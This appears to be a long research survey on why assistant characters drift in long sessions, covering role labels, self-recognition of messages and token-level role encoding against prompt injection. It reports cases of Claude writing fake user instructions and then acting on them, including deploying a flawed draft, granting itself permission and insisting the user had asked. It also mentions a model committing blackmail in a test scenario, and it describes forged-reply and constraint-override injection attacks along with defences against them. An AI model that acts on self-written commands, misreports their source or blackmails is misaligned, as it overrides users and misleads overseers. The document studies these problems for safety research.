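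Compaction didn't reliably reset the drift either. When a session outgrows the model's context window, the software compacts it by replacing older material with something shorter, such as a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average.

The researchers also shuffled the real sessions and, separately, replaced them with unrelated ones. The shuffled and unrelated sessions both had nearly the same effect as the originals, with an average difference of less than 0.02 points. The models seem to respond quickly to real agent work in the context, whatever its order, and then stay at roughly the same level, so "drift" is a slightly misleading name for this result.

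*Drift No More?* (2025) found a similar levelling-off in much shorter conversations and described it with a simple recurrence:

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

*D*ₜ is the model's distance from a reference model at turn *t*, *g* is the systematic pull on that distance, *η*ₜ is bounded noise and *δ*ₜ is the effect of any reminder. Suppose, for example, that *g*(*D*) is 0.3 − 0.5*D* and there is no noise or reminder. Starting from 0, the distance rises to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, and approaches 0.6, where the pull is zero. A constant reminder effect of 0.1 would lower that level to 0.4. Under this description, a model can depart from its starting behaviour without getting steadily worse.

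### What a preference for Python shows

A model that names a favourite language has changed its manner of speaking, but not necessarily its values or what it would refuse to do. None of the 25 questions asks for anything harmful or gives the model a reason to deceive someone. Answers to direct questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", also barely changed. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 on those questions and 0.61 on the coding ones.

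The scoring also assumes that a cautious disclaimer indicates the trained assistant character, which may not be true of every model. Opus 4.1 averaged only 0.88 after meaningless filler, so it seems to state preferences by default. The researchers say they measured register, and they warn against using the results to call one model safer than another.

The change can still matter in practice. When the researchers asked for a single shell command with no introduction, the four Claude models from the main comparison complied 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. The effect did not appear with a stricter request for one exact piece of JSON. Real context helped the models supply the right arguments when they continued the original work with tools, probably because it contained the relevant files and error messages.

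One experiment tried to connect the register to the Assistant Axis. The researchers steered Qwen3-32B toward the assistant end after a real session, and its position on the axis recovered, but its score on the questions fell by 0.24. The axis and the questions may measure different things. But the steering may also have been too weak, because the researchers steered at only one layer, while Lu and colleagues had needed to cap several layers to get an effect.

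Measuring a model's goals would come closer to measuring its values. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether agents kept pursuing an objective from the system prompt in a simulation with a budget and stocks. Some apparent drift came from ambiguity in the prompt, so a model can depart from what the developer intended without departing from what it was told. GPT-5-mini had trouble keeping to its goal until the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held, after which it kept to the goal consistently.

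### Reminders and placebos

*ContextEcho* reversed the change in register by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens. The exchange consists of a statement that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example in which it answers a request with one bare command. The paper also tested placebos with the same structure but unrelated content, to check whether any fresh exchange would have the same effect. The tests used Sonnet 5 on ten sessions, with 300 answers for each version.

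| Text inserted after or around the session | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: writing short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: converting units | 2.00 |
| Placebo: making numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions, before and after the session | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and a half of the reminder's improvement, so part of the effect is a generic reset. On other strict formatting tasks, the reminder had no real advantage over a placebo. Sonnet 5 complied 82.1% of the time without an insertion, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo.

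The reminder does better on the personal questions because it practically dictates the answers. A model that has just been told it has no aesthetic preferences will probably repeat that when asked about beautiful code. The clearest example is Opus 4.1, which scored about 0.9 after both the filler and the real session. It had no drift to correct, yet the reminder raised its score to 2.77. The reminder seems to impose a register whether or not the model has drifted from it.

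### Attention decay

An older explanation of drift concerns characters that developers assign in a system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as replying in French or sounding joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its instructions less and less within eight rounds.

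They suspected attention. When a transformer produces a token, each of its attention heads distributes weights that add up to one over the tokens so far, and the weights determine how much information the head takes from each of them. The share that goes to the system prompt is

*π*(*t*) = Σᵢ *α*ₜ,ᵢ

where the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt and *α*ₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token *i* at step *t*. As the conversation grows, more tokens compete for the same total. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share fell sharply between turns but stayed nearly flat while the model was writing its own reply. Simple dilution would have caused a smooth decline throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that the other speaker's words do most of the damage, and they support this with an idealised mathematical model in which unfamiliar text spreads the token vectors over a wider range of directions.

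Their remedy, split-softmax, replaces *π* with *π*ᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so the total remains one. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Split-softmax improved stability but reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test. Near the start of the conversation it worked better than repeating the system prompt, but later it worked less well.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that observing attention decay and drift together doesn't prove that one causes the other. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) argues that attention weights are a poor measure of a prompt's influence, because some tokens receive a lot of weight but contain little information about the prompt. But it also found that increasing attention to the prompt to offset dilution could remove or reverse the forgetting. So dilution probably does weaken instructions, even if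 the raw weights don't show by how much.

Fading attention doesn't fully explain drift in assigned characters. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, four models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full character description at intervals reduced drift by 35% to 38%. When a second model wrote specific corrections, for instance because the student had become too attentive, drift fell by 87%. Both kinds of insertion affected only the next reply, so how long the effect lasted can't explain why repeating the description helped so much less.

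Attention decay is an even weaker explanation for the *ContextEcho* results. Filler of the same length should dilute attention to earlier text about as much as a real session does, and the drift gap subtracts the filler's effect. The remaining difference must come mainly from the session's content.

### Conversations between models

Li and colleagues also observed that as the model lost its own instruction, it gradually took on its partner's. Attention decay alone doesn't explain this. It could explain why a model forgets to reply in French, but not why it becomes joyful like its partner. The joyful messages had the correct user label, so this resembles the persona-bleed conjecture, in which a model's character absorbs the tone of someone else's text.

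More recent work has followed conversations between models until they reach an attractor state, a pattern they settle into and tend not to leave. In 2025, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with few words. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, settled into a similar state before a dialogue was half over.

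Other models drift toward less mystical subjects. A forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, reports that two copies of GPT-5.2 talking to each other tend to start designing things. In one example, they exchanged revised versions of a career plan called a "Growth Contract", and each asked the other for personal details that neither had.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* measured the effect in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The researchers converted each message into an embedding and tracked how the embeddings changed over the conversation. When copies of the same model debated, their messages started close to those of other models but ended in a region characteristic of that model, even when the researchers assigned no sides. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each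 debated itself.

Some models shifted toward their partners much more than others. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 means a model finishes where it would have with a copy of itself, and 1 means it moves all the way to its partner's usual position. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

Role confusion could occur in these conversations without any forgery. Each model correctly receives its partner's messages under the user label, but an assistant wrote them. Ye and colleagues found that models represent text in an assistant's style mainly as assistant text, even when it carries another role's label. Two copies of the same model might therefore each represent most of the conversation as its own words and continue it on that basis.

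None of these studies ran a role probe, and a simpler explanation than role confusion is that each model responds to warmth with slightly more warmth. The tone would then escalate even when both models identify the speakers correctly. Relabelling the speakers is one way to tell the two explanations apart. Conversations with people are less likely to cause role confusion, since most users don't write like chat assistants.

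### Position and perceived system status

The best evidence linking role confusion to drift in ordinary conversations concerns the system prompt. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b identifies system text mainly by its distance from the start of the input. They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens in. Unlabelled text at the beginning scored close to 100% Systemness, while the system prompt scored about 5%. Even when the system prompt came first, its Systemness fell quickly from token to token.

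The probe can't have learned this rule from its own training, where every role appeared at the same positions. The model most likely learned it because system prompts nearly always come first, which makes position as good a cue as the label.

This misreading also predicts behaviour to some extent. Ye and colleagues collected 160 prompts in which the system and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness, measured before the model replied, predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user. The number of tokens predicted this with an AUROC of 0.59.

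This could affect a persona in a system prompt. Suppose a company puts two pages of rules before the description of the character its chatbot should play. The model may represent the description as something other than system text, and so give it less weight when a user's messages encourage different behavior. The persona would then be easier to displace, even though its label is correct and nobody is attacking the model.

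But the effect doesn't explain gradual drift, because it depends on the persona's distance from the start of the input, which doesn't change as the conversation gets longer. Since later messages can't alter the encoding of earlier ones, a persona in the first few lines should have the same Systemness on the hundredth turn as on the first. Many of the instructions that Li and colleagues used were a single sentence at the beginning, where Systemness should be highest, and their model still stopped following them within eight rounds. Position can make a persona weak from the start, but something else must weaken it during the conversation.

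Low Systemness may not be enough to weaken a persona. In Fraile Navarro's experiments with the agent Paul, the software added the persona after more than 27,000 characters of other instructions in the system prompt. If position affected Systemness in Claude Opus 4.5 as it does in gpt-oss-20b, the description of Paul would have scored very low. Yet the persona survived in every session that kept it in the prompt. The users weren't trying to change the character, though, and the result might have been different if they had been. Nobody has measured the position effect in Claude, and Ye and colleagues expect it to vary between models.

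### Assigned and trained characters

The default assistant doesn't depend on a system prompt the way an assigned character does. Training has built it into the model's weights, so it doesn't rely on text whose status could fade. When the software dropped the description of Paul, the assigned character, most of the agents that failed went back to being Claude without any instruction to do so. Increasing the number of automated checks from one to fifteen didn't make failure more likely, and restoring the description mid-conversation brought Paul back in all five attempts.

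The trained character still drifts. Lu and colleagues observed drift in emotional and philosophical chats that had no system prompt, so a loss of Systemness can't have caused it. Position can't easily explain the drift in coding sessions either, because the filler control moves the question as far from the start as the real session does. Position alone would lower both scores equally and leave no gap between them.

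Position might still affect the trained character indirectly, if the model represents the assistant label at the start of each reply less clearly late in a long conversation. Ye and colleagues found that position strongly affected system text, but they didn't test whether Assistantness also declines over thousands of turns. The *ContextEcho* results give little reason to expect such a decline, since most of the drift appeared within 25 steps and the gap did not widen after that.

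## How models mark their own messages, and what happens when the mark is edited

The label that opens each reply can steady the assistant character only if the model distinguishes its own text from other text. In October 2026, Li and colleagues (not the team that studied attention decay) tested whether models do this. Their paper, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, compares 25 open-weight models from 14 developers, with 7 to 320 billion parameters.

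### The same text under three labels

The test uses 150 short, neutral texts, such as a description of a ledger page with three numbered entries. None of them contains "I" or "you", names a role or gives an instruction. Each text appears once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message, in the model's own chat template. In the main test, this message opens the conversation, and the same user message follows it in all three versions. Any difference in the activations must therefore come from the role label and any formatting the template adds with it.

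The models hadn't written any of these texts. A model's "own" message here is one that the template assigns to the assistant.

At each layer, Li and colleagues measured the distances between the three versions' activations. If *D*(U, S) is the distance between the user and system versions, and so on, the distance ratio for the assistant role is

*R*(A) = *D*(U, S) / [(*D*(A, U) + *D*(A, S)) / 2]

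A small *R*(A) means that the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. Suppose *D*(U, S) is 2, *D*(A, U) is 9 and *D*(A, S) is 7. Then *R*(A) is 2/8, or 0.25. The ratio is 7/5.5, or about 1.27, for the user role and 9/4.5, or 2, for the system role. If all three distances were equal, every ratio would be 1.

Li and colleagues say a layer carries a self-index if *R*(A) is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of 75 held-out texts. A model has a self-index if some layer beyond the first third of the network carries it, either on the message itself or at the last token before the reply. Thirteen of the 25 models have one. In Qwen3.8-27B, *R*(A) was the smallest ratio at all 64 layers in every held-out text.

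The assistant's ratio is smallest exactly when the user and system versions are the closest pair. A model could separate assistant text from user text clearly and still fail the test, because it separates system text from both even more clearly. So the lack of a self-index doesn't prove that a model encodes roles weakly. The test also leaves out the tool label, which matters most for prompt injection.

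### Effects on the next token

The mark affects a model's predictions even when nobody asks about authorship. Li and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities at each position of the message under different labels. If two versions differ by a small vector *δ* at the last layer, the divergence between their predictions is approximately

½ *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*

where *F*, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. Doubling *δ* quadruples the divergence. The assistant label should therefore change the predictions about 1/*R*(A)² times as much as a switch between user and system does. For a ratio of 0.25, that is 16 times as much. Across the 25 models, the two quantities had a rank correlation of 0.94. The fitted exponent was 1.57 instead of 2, with an interval (1.25 to 2.13) that includes 2.

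To judge the size of the effect, the researchers changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, for example "hospital" to "school". In models that could also identify their own messages, this shifted the predictions only 8% as much as changing the assistant label to the user label did. In models with neither that ability nor a self-index, it shifted them 81% as much, so being the author of a message makes little more difference to those models than a small change of setting.

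### Who wrote the previous message?

Li and colleagues then asked each model whether the assistant, the user or the system had written the message before the question. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" for them at least ten percentage points more often than for anyone else's. Seven models passed. These are their rates in the mode with reasoning, although MiMo answered without writing any:

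| Model | "You" for its own messages | "You" for user or system messages (higher rate) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |

All seven models that recognise their own messages have a self-index. Six other models have one but don't recognise their messages, so a model can contain the information without using it to answer. None of the 12 models without a self-index passed. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of all seven falling among the 13 models with a self-index would be 1,716/480,700, or about 0.004. That calculation treats the models as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since two of the seven are Qwen3.8 models and two are gpt-oss models. The pass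 mark is also low, since EXAONE passed with 17%.

The order of the conversation also matters. In a second test, on 17 models, the message came after a user's request, as a real reply would. Gemma-4-31B, which had shown neither property in the main test, showed both. Again, no model recognised its messages without a self-index. Neither property correlated with the models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily keep better track of its own words.

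### Editing the mark

Li and colleagues next changed the mark directly. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. They then edited the activations *x* at each token:

*x* ← *x* + (*yB* − *xB*)*B*ᵀ

The columns of *B* are the eight directions, and *y* is the activation at the same token when the text has the other label. The product *xB* gives the coordinates of *x* along those directions. The edit replaces them with the coordinates of *y* and leaves the rest of *x* unchanged. For example, with a single direction, if the coordinate of *x* is 6 and that of *y* is 1, the edit changes the 6 to 1.

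Removal gives the model's own message the coordinates of a user message, and installation does the reverse. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the two original rates of "you" each edit closed. A figure above 100% means the edit overshot.

| Model | "You" for own message | "You" for user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
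| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

With the mark removed, no model answered "you" for its own message more than 7% of the time. Editing eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The edits did no general damage, since the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers at least 93% of the time.

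Installation was less reliable. In GLM-5.3-Flash it closed only 9% of the gap, and 21% when the researchers used 64 directions per layer. The eight directions seem to hold something these models need to recognise their own messages, but adding it to a user message isn't always enough to make the model treat that message as its own.

### The number game

Li and colleagues devised a two-player guessing game to test whether a model uses the mark for anything besides answering questions about authorship. If it didn't, the mark would have little practical importance. In the game, the setter chooses a secret number and the guesser tries to find it. The system message explains the rules, and then a message announces that its writer is the setter. The model should tell the user to go ahead and guess if that message has the assistant label, and should guess a number itself if the message has the user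 label. Nobody asks who wrote the announcement, but the model has to identify its writer to work out who "I" refers to.

MiMo and EXAONE usually acted as the setter regardless of who made the announcement, so the researchers excluded them. The other models took the correct role in a preliminary check. The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to the share of games in which the model acted as the setter. The second version of the system message adds a sentence that tells the model to answer ordinary questions directly.

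| Model | Removal, first version | Removal, second version | Installation, first version | Installation, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 | 0 | +5 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 | −36 | +56 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | excluded | −100 | excluded | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 | 0 | +52 | +66 |

Thirteen of the 18 edits moved the model toward the other part, and the remaining five had no effect. Random directions changed the share by at most two points. The model's choice of part therefore depends at least partly on the mark.

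Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B stopped recognising its own message after the mark was removed, but it still acted as the setter in every game. It must have had another way to tell who was speaking, possibly the role name in the label, which the edits left unchanged and later tokens could still attend to.

### An empty reasoning block

The template for Qwen3.8-27B puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages but not before user or system messages. When Li and colleagues left that block out and ran the model without reasoning, the rate at which it answered "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Although the role name was still there, the assistant version was then distinct from the others at only nine of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network. By the paper's criterion, the model no longer had a self-index.

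Recognition depends less on the mark in other cases. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.8-27B still recognized 63% of its own messages without the block. The gpt-oss templates add two tokens to assistant messages. When the researchers hid these tokens from all later ones, recognition fell from 77% to 61% in the smaller model and from 97% to 94% in the larger one. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index even though their templates add nothing to assistant messages.

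Li and colleagues argue that the mark is more than template formatting, because putting it in a user message, which has no such formatting, makes a model identify the message as its own. This shows that the models use an internal mark, but not that the role name alone would have produced one, because all seven models that recognised their messages in the main test have templates that add something to earlier assistant messages. Gemma-4-31B is an exception in the second test, since its template adds nothing.

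The formatting also complicates a comparison between generations of Qwen. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index, so Li and colleagues suspect that training makes the difference. However, the two older models' templates don't add the empty block. Since Qwen3.8-27B loses most of its mark without that block, the template could account for much of the difference.

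### Neutral text and misleading style

These results seem to conflict with the finding that style overrides labels. Both sets of experiments included gpt-oss-20b. Role probes on this model classified user-style text mostly as user text, even under a tool label. Yet in the authorship test, the model correctly identified 78% of its own messages and attributed none of the user's messages to itself.

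The likely explanation is that the texts in the authorship test have no conversational style, so the label is the only evidence of who wrote them. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on neutral web text for the same reason, and those probes learned to tell the labels apart. A model may thus be able to read a label when nothing contradicts it but still give more weight to style when the two disagree.

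Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running the self-index measurement on text in a strong user or assistant style. The experiments also give the model different tasks. A direct question about authorship gives the model an occasion to check the label, especially if it reasons before answering, whereas an agent summarising a web page has no such occasion.

### Knowing the author and keeping the character

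Neither the authorship question nor the number game measures the assistant character. The same polite assistant can play either the setter or the guesser. Li and colleagues didn't check whether an edited model became less cautious, changed its tone or moved along the Assistant Axis, so removing the mark might not change the character at all.

Recognition can also persist through a complete change of character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* gave Llama-3.1-70B 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and had each write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then judged every summary, both as the default assistant and as each persona. The summaries appeared inside a user message, so the role label couldn't reveal who wrote them.

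The default assistant gave an 89% probability that it had written the librarian's summaries and a 5% probability that it had written the pirate's. The personas averaged 78% for their own summaries, and no persona claimed another's summaries more strongly than the writer did. A model playing a pirate can still recognise what the pirate wrote, even though it has left the assistant character.

As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with 97% probability, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with only 30%. The better guide to whether a persona far from the assistant would claim a text was how much more predictable the text was for that persona than for the default assistant. The text's predictability for the persona alone was a poor guide. When the experimenter tried each of 22 other personas in place of the assistant in this comparison, the assistant ranked among the three best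 reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive personas.

This suggests that the model can still use the assistant as a standard of comparison while playing someone else. The evidence is correlational, and it concerns recognition from wording rather than from labels.

### Two copies with one memory

Role labels identify which role a message belongs to, but not which of two assistants wrote it. This becomes a problem when models share internal states instead of text. A transformer stores numbers called keys and values for each token it processes, and uses attention to retrieve information from this key-value cache when processing later tokens. Some systems let one model read another's cache directly.

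Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, linked two copies of the same model in this way, using Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each copy read a private card about choosing a delivery service. One card might set fastest delivery as the priority, and the other highest reliability. Both cards named the two participants and gave the priority of a bystander called Robin. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge for Thursday deliveries, so a receiver that could report the surcharge must have read the partner's memory.

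At each attention head, the link combined what the receiver would have read from its own memory with what it would have read from its partner's:

*o* = *o*(own) + *β*[*o*(partner) − *o*(own)]

*β* = *wZ*(partner) / [*Z*(own) + *wZ*(partner)]

*Z* is the total unnormalised attention that a memory receives, and *w* is a weight that the experimenter sets. If *Z* is the same for both memories, *β* is 1/2 when *w* is 1 and 2/3 when *w* is 2.

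At equal weight, the receiver gave the partner's surcharge in every answer. When asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, it gave the partner's priority about 49% of the time in both models. It never did so without the link. At double weight, the rate rose to 96% in Qwen and 85% in Llama. In one episode, Qwen had already written a note choosing the most reliable plan. Its later reflection on that note described choosing the fastest plan and gave the partner's code word as its own.

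Rewriting the partner's card in the third person, so that it described the partner by name, hardly changed the result. But when the partner sent a short text message signed with its name, the receiver never mistook the partner's priority for its own.

Xu suspected that token position caused the errors. In the first version of the link, the partner's memory occupied the same positions as the receiver's, and a cache records each token's position but not whose it was. Moving the partner's memory in front of the receiver's reduced the errors from 49% to 5% in Qwen, but only from 49% to 43% in Llama. When Xu asked Llama which priority it was using now, the share of answers naming the partner's fell from 49.5% before the move to 5.8% afterwards. After the move, Llama's answers therefore usually named its own priority as the one it was using, but often named the partner's as the one it had been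 given.

The receiver made fewer mistakes about itself but still often misidentified who owned what. When Xu asked for the partner's priority, Qwen answered correctly in 17.3% of cases before the move and 12.8% after it. It named Robin's priority more often than the correct one. The receiver also couldn't report the problem reliably. At double weight, Qwen said in 96.1% of answers that someone had inserted another participant's memory into its own, but it also said this in 93.9% of answers when the inserted memory was a copy of its own.

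Xu tested two small models and recorded only what they said, not what they did. The experiment still shows that a model can take in information correctly while losing track of whose it is. This confusion is unlikely to show in the assistant character here, because both copies have the same default character. The receiver could adopt its partner's goal and sound just as it did before.

### Whose emotion does the model represent?

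If a model's character absorbed other speakers' tone because the model confused the speakers, we would expect the model to have trouble keeping their emotions apart. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with each speaker randomly assigned an emotion. They then extracted directions for both speakers' emotions from the activations on each speaker's turns.

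Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion separately, in nearly orthogonal directions. But these directions are tied to positions in the conversation rather than to particular speakers. The human's emotion during the human's turn had nearly the same direction as the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. Replacing the speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results. The researchers found no separate set of emotion directions reserved for the assistant.

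This differs from the self-index, which sets the assistant's messages apart from everyone else's. The two findings are compatible, since a model could mark the source of a message and still use the same machinery to represent any speaker's feelings. But Claude wasn't among the 25 models in the self-index study, so no one has measured both in the same model.

The separation also appears in ordinary exchanges. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as a complaint about a useless answer. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings at the start of the assistant's turn. The readings at the start of the turn predicted the emotion of the reply, with a correlation of 0.87. Claude was evidently preparing its own response instead of copying the user's state.

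That counts against the simplest form of persona bleed, in which the assistant takes on the user's mood because the model confuses the two speakers. The user's mood could still affect the assistant without that confusion, since the directions for the other speaker's emotion also seemed to contain some information about how the current speaker might react.

The researchers also looked for a representation of a character's emotional state that persists even when the emotion is unrelated to the current words. A classifier did well on held-out dialogues, but on natural documents it responded weakly and to passages with little emotional content. They suspect that the model instead retrieves a character's state from earlier text as needed. This would fit the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends heavily on the latest message. Emotions are only one part of a character, but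 they can affect its behavior. In a test scenario, an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 committed blackmail 22% of the time without steering, and steering it toward desperation made blackmail more likely.

### Models that obey their own words

Models can also mistake who wrote a message without any edit or attacker. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, January 2026) describes a session in which Dwyer asked Claude to find the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude found them, then wrote that they were all intentional and added "Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude insisted that the instruction had come from him. In another session, Claude asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for flights, then answered as the user and promised to check the remaining routes by hand.

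Other users have reported similar cases. Young and a colleague used Claude Code to monitor training runs in a loop, with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Between checks, they saw it write itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then act on it, sometimes by changing how it monitored the run. A reply to their forum post describes Claude asking for permission to save some changes and then granting itself permission. When the user objected, Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it would disregard it.

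Such a case requires two errors. The model first writes a line that belongs to the user, as any text predictor might if it loses track of whose turn it is, and later treats that line as a real instruction. If the line still has the assistant label, the second error is role confusion in the strict sense, in which user-like style or the imitation marker "Human:" outweighs the label. That error would also resemble the effect of the removal edit, after which a model no longer recognised its own message.

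The software around the model may be at fault instead. Dwyer at first thought that Claude Code was storing the model's internal messages under the user's label, in which case the model would have read the label correctly but the label would have been wrong. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he notes that readers had seen the same behaviour in other interfaces and with other companies' models, often as a conversation approached the limit of the context window. A bug in one program is therefore less likely to explain all the cases. Determining the cause of any one case would require the exact string the model received, including the labels, which the published reports don't provide.

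When Claude followed its own instructions, its manner hardly changed. It deployed a website or adjusted a monitoring schedule as a willing assistant would, and when Dwyer challenged it about the errors in his draft, it offered to fix them.

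## Whether stronger role encoding would stabilize the character

A role label takes up only a few tokens. Every other token enters the model the same way whoever wrote it, so the word "deploy" starts as the same list of numbers in a user's request, on a web page and in the model's own notes. Several research teams have tried to stop prompt injection by marking every token with its source. If weak role encoding also makes the assistant character less stable, their methods should make it more stable, but the teams measured little besides the effect on prompt injection.

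### Shortcuts in place of roles

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach a model to use role labels to tell messages apart. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to teach it the instruction hierarchy. They then gave the model system messages that required it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and added a sentence telling it to ignore the constraints. The model should still refuse if that sentence is in the user's message, but it has good reason to answer if the sentence is in the system message, because the source that imposed the rule has also lifted it.

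Fine-tuning changed the model's refusal rate from 100% to 99.8% in the first case and from 74% to 99.2% in the second. Training had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking, and it had apparently learned to refuse whenever the suspicious sentence appeared.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to see what a model learns when it has no attacks to memorise. In each example, the user's text could be read as either material to process or a command. In one, the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct output is "Hypothetical", and a model that starts to discuss immortality has treated the user's text as an instruction. After training, the model resisted attacks much better, but its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped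 the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to obey certain kinds of task, whichever message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data corrected this and raised resistance to one set of hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%.

The retrained model used a different shortcut, obeying whatever came first. In a simple password test, putting a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction reduced accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the instruction's position numbers also gradually weakened its effect. This agrees with the later finding that gpt-oss-20b recognises system text mainly by its distance from the start of the input.

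Wang and colleagues expect any training set to leave some shortcut open, so they tried to strengthen the true signal of role. A transformer receives a position number with each token, and they left a gap in the numbering between the system and user messages. With a gap of 512, for example, a user message that would have begun at position 9 begins at 521. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this raised resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma 2 9B. Resistance to hijacking improved less, from 33% to 37% in Llama and from 37% to 50% in Gemma, and Llama got slightly worse on one of the other tests. Llama's accuracy on genuine passwords fell by only one or two percentage points.

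The method separates one system message from one user message. In a long conversation the speakers alternate, and it isn't obvious how a gap in the numbering should mark the assistant's tenth reply. The tests also don't measure character.

### Marking every token

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for the role to each token's usual vector:

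*x*ₘ = *e*(token *m*) + *s*(role of token *m*)

The roles are system, user, outside data and the model's own output. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, the four role vectors add only 16,384 parameters to the billions it already has. The software assigns the role, so an attacker who writes text on a web page can't change that text's role vector.

One of their attacks is especially relevant to the assistant character because it forges the assistant's words. The injected text contains a false reply to the user's request, followed by a new instruction, as if the first task were finished. In a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions, the role vectors raised resistance to this attack from 7% to 40%. They raised average resistance across four attacks from 51% to 66%, and the general quality of the answers stayed about the same. The vectors helped only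 when special delimiter tokens separated the sections. With plain-text headings instead, average resistance over 17 attacks was 24.8% without the vectors and 24.5% with them.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees and leave those of instruction tokens alone. They split each vector into pairs of numbers and replace each pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*). The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original. The rotation is fixed, so it adds nothing to train, but the model needs fine-tuning to get used to it. The team fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, with no attacks among them, and compared the rotation with learned vectors of the kind Wu and colleagues use. The standard models also had special delimiters. These are average attack success rates:

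| Test | Standard model | Learned vector | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands in text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Commands in code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Structured queries, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| Structured queries, new attacks | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

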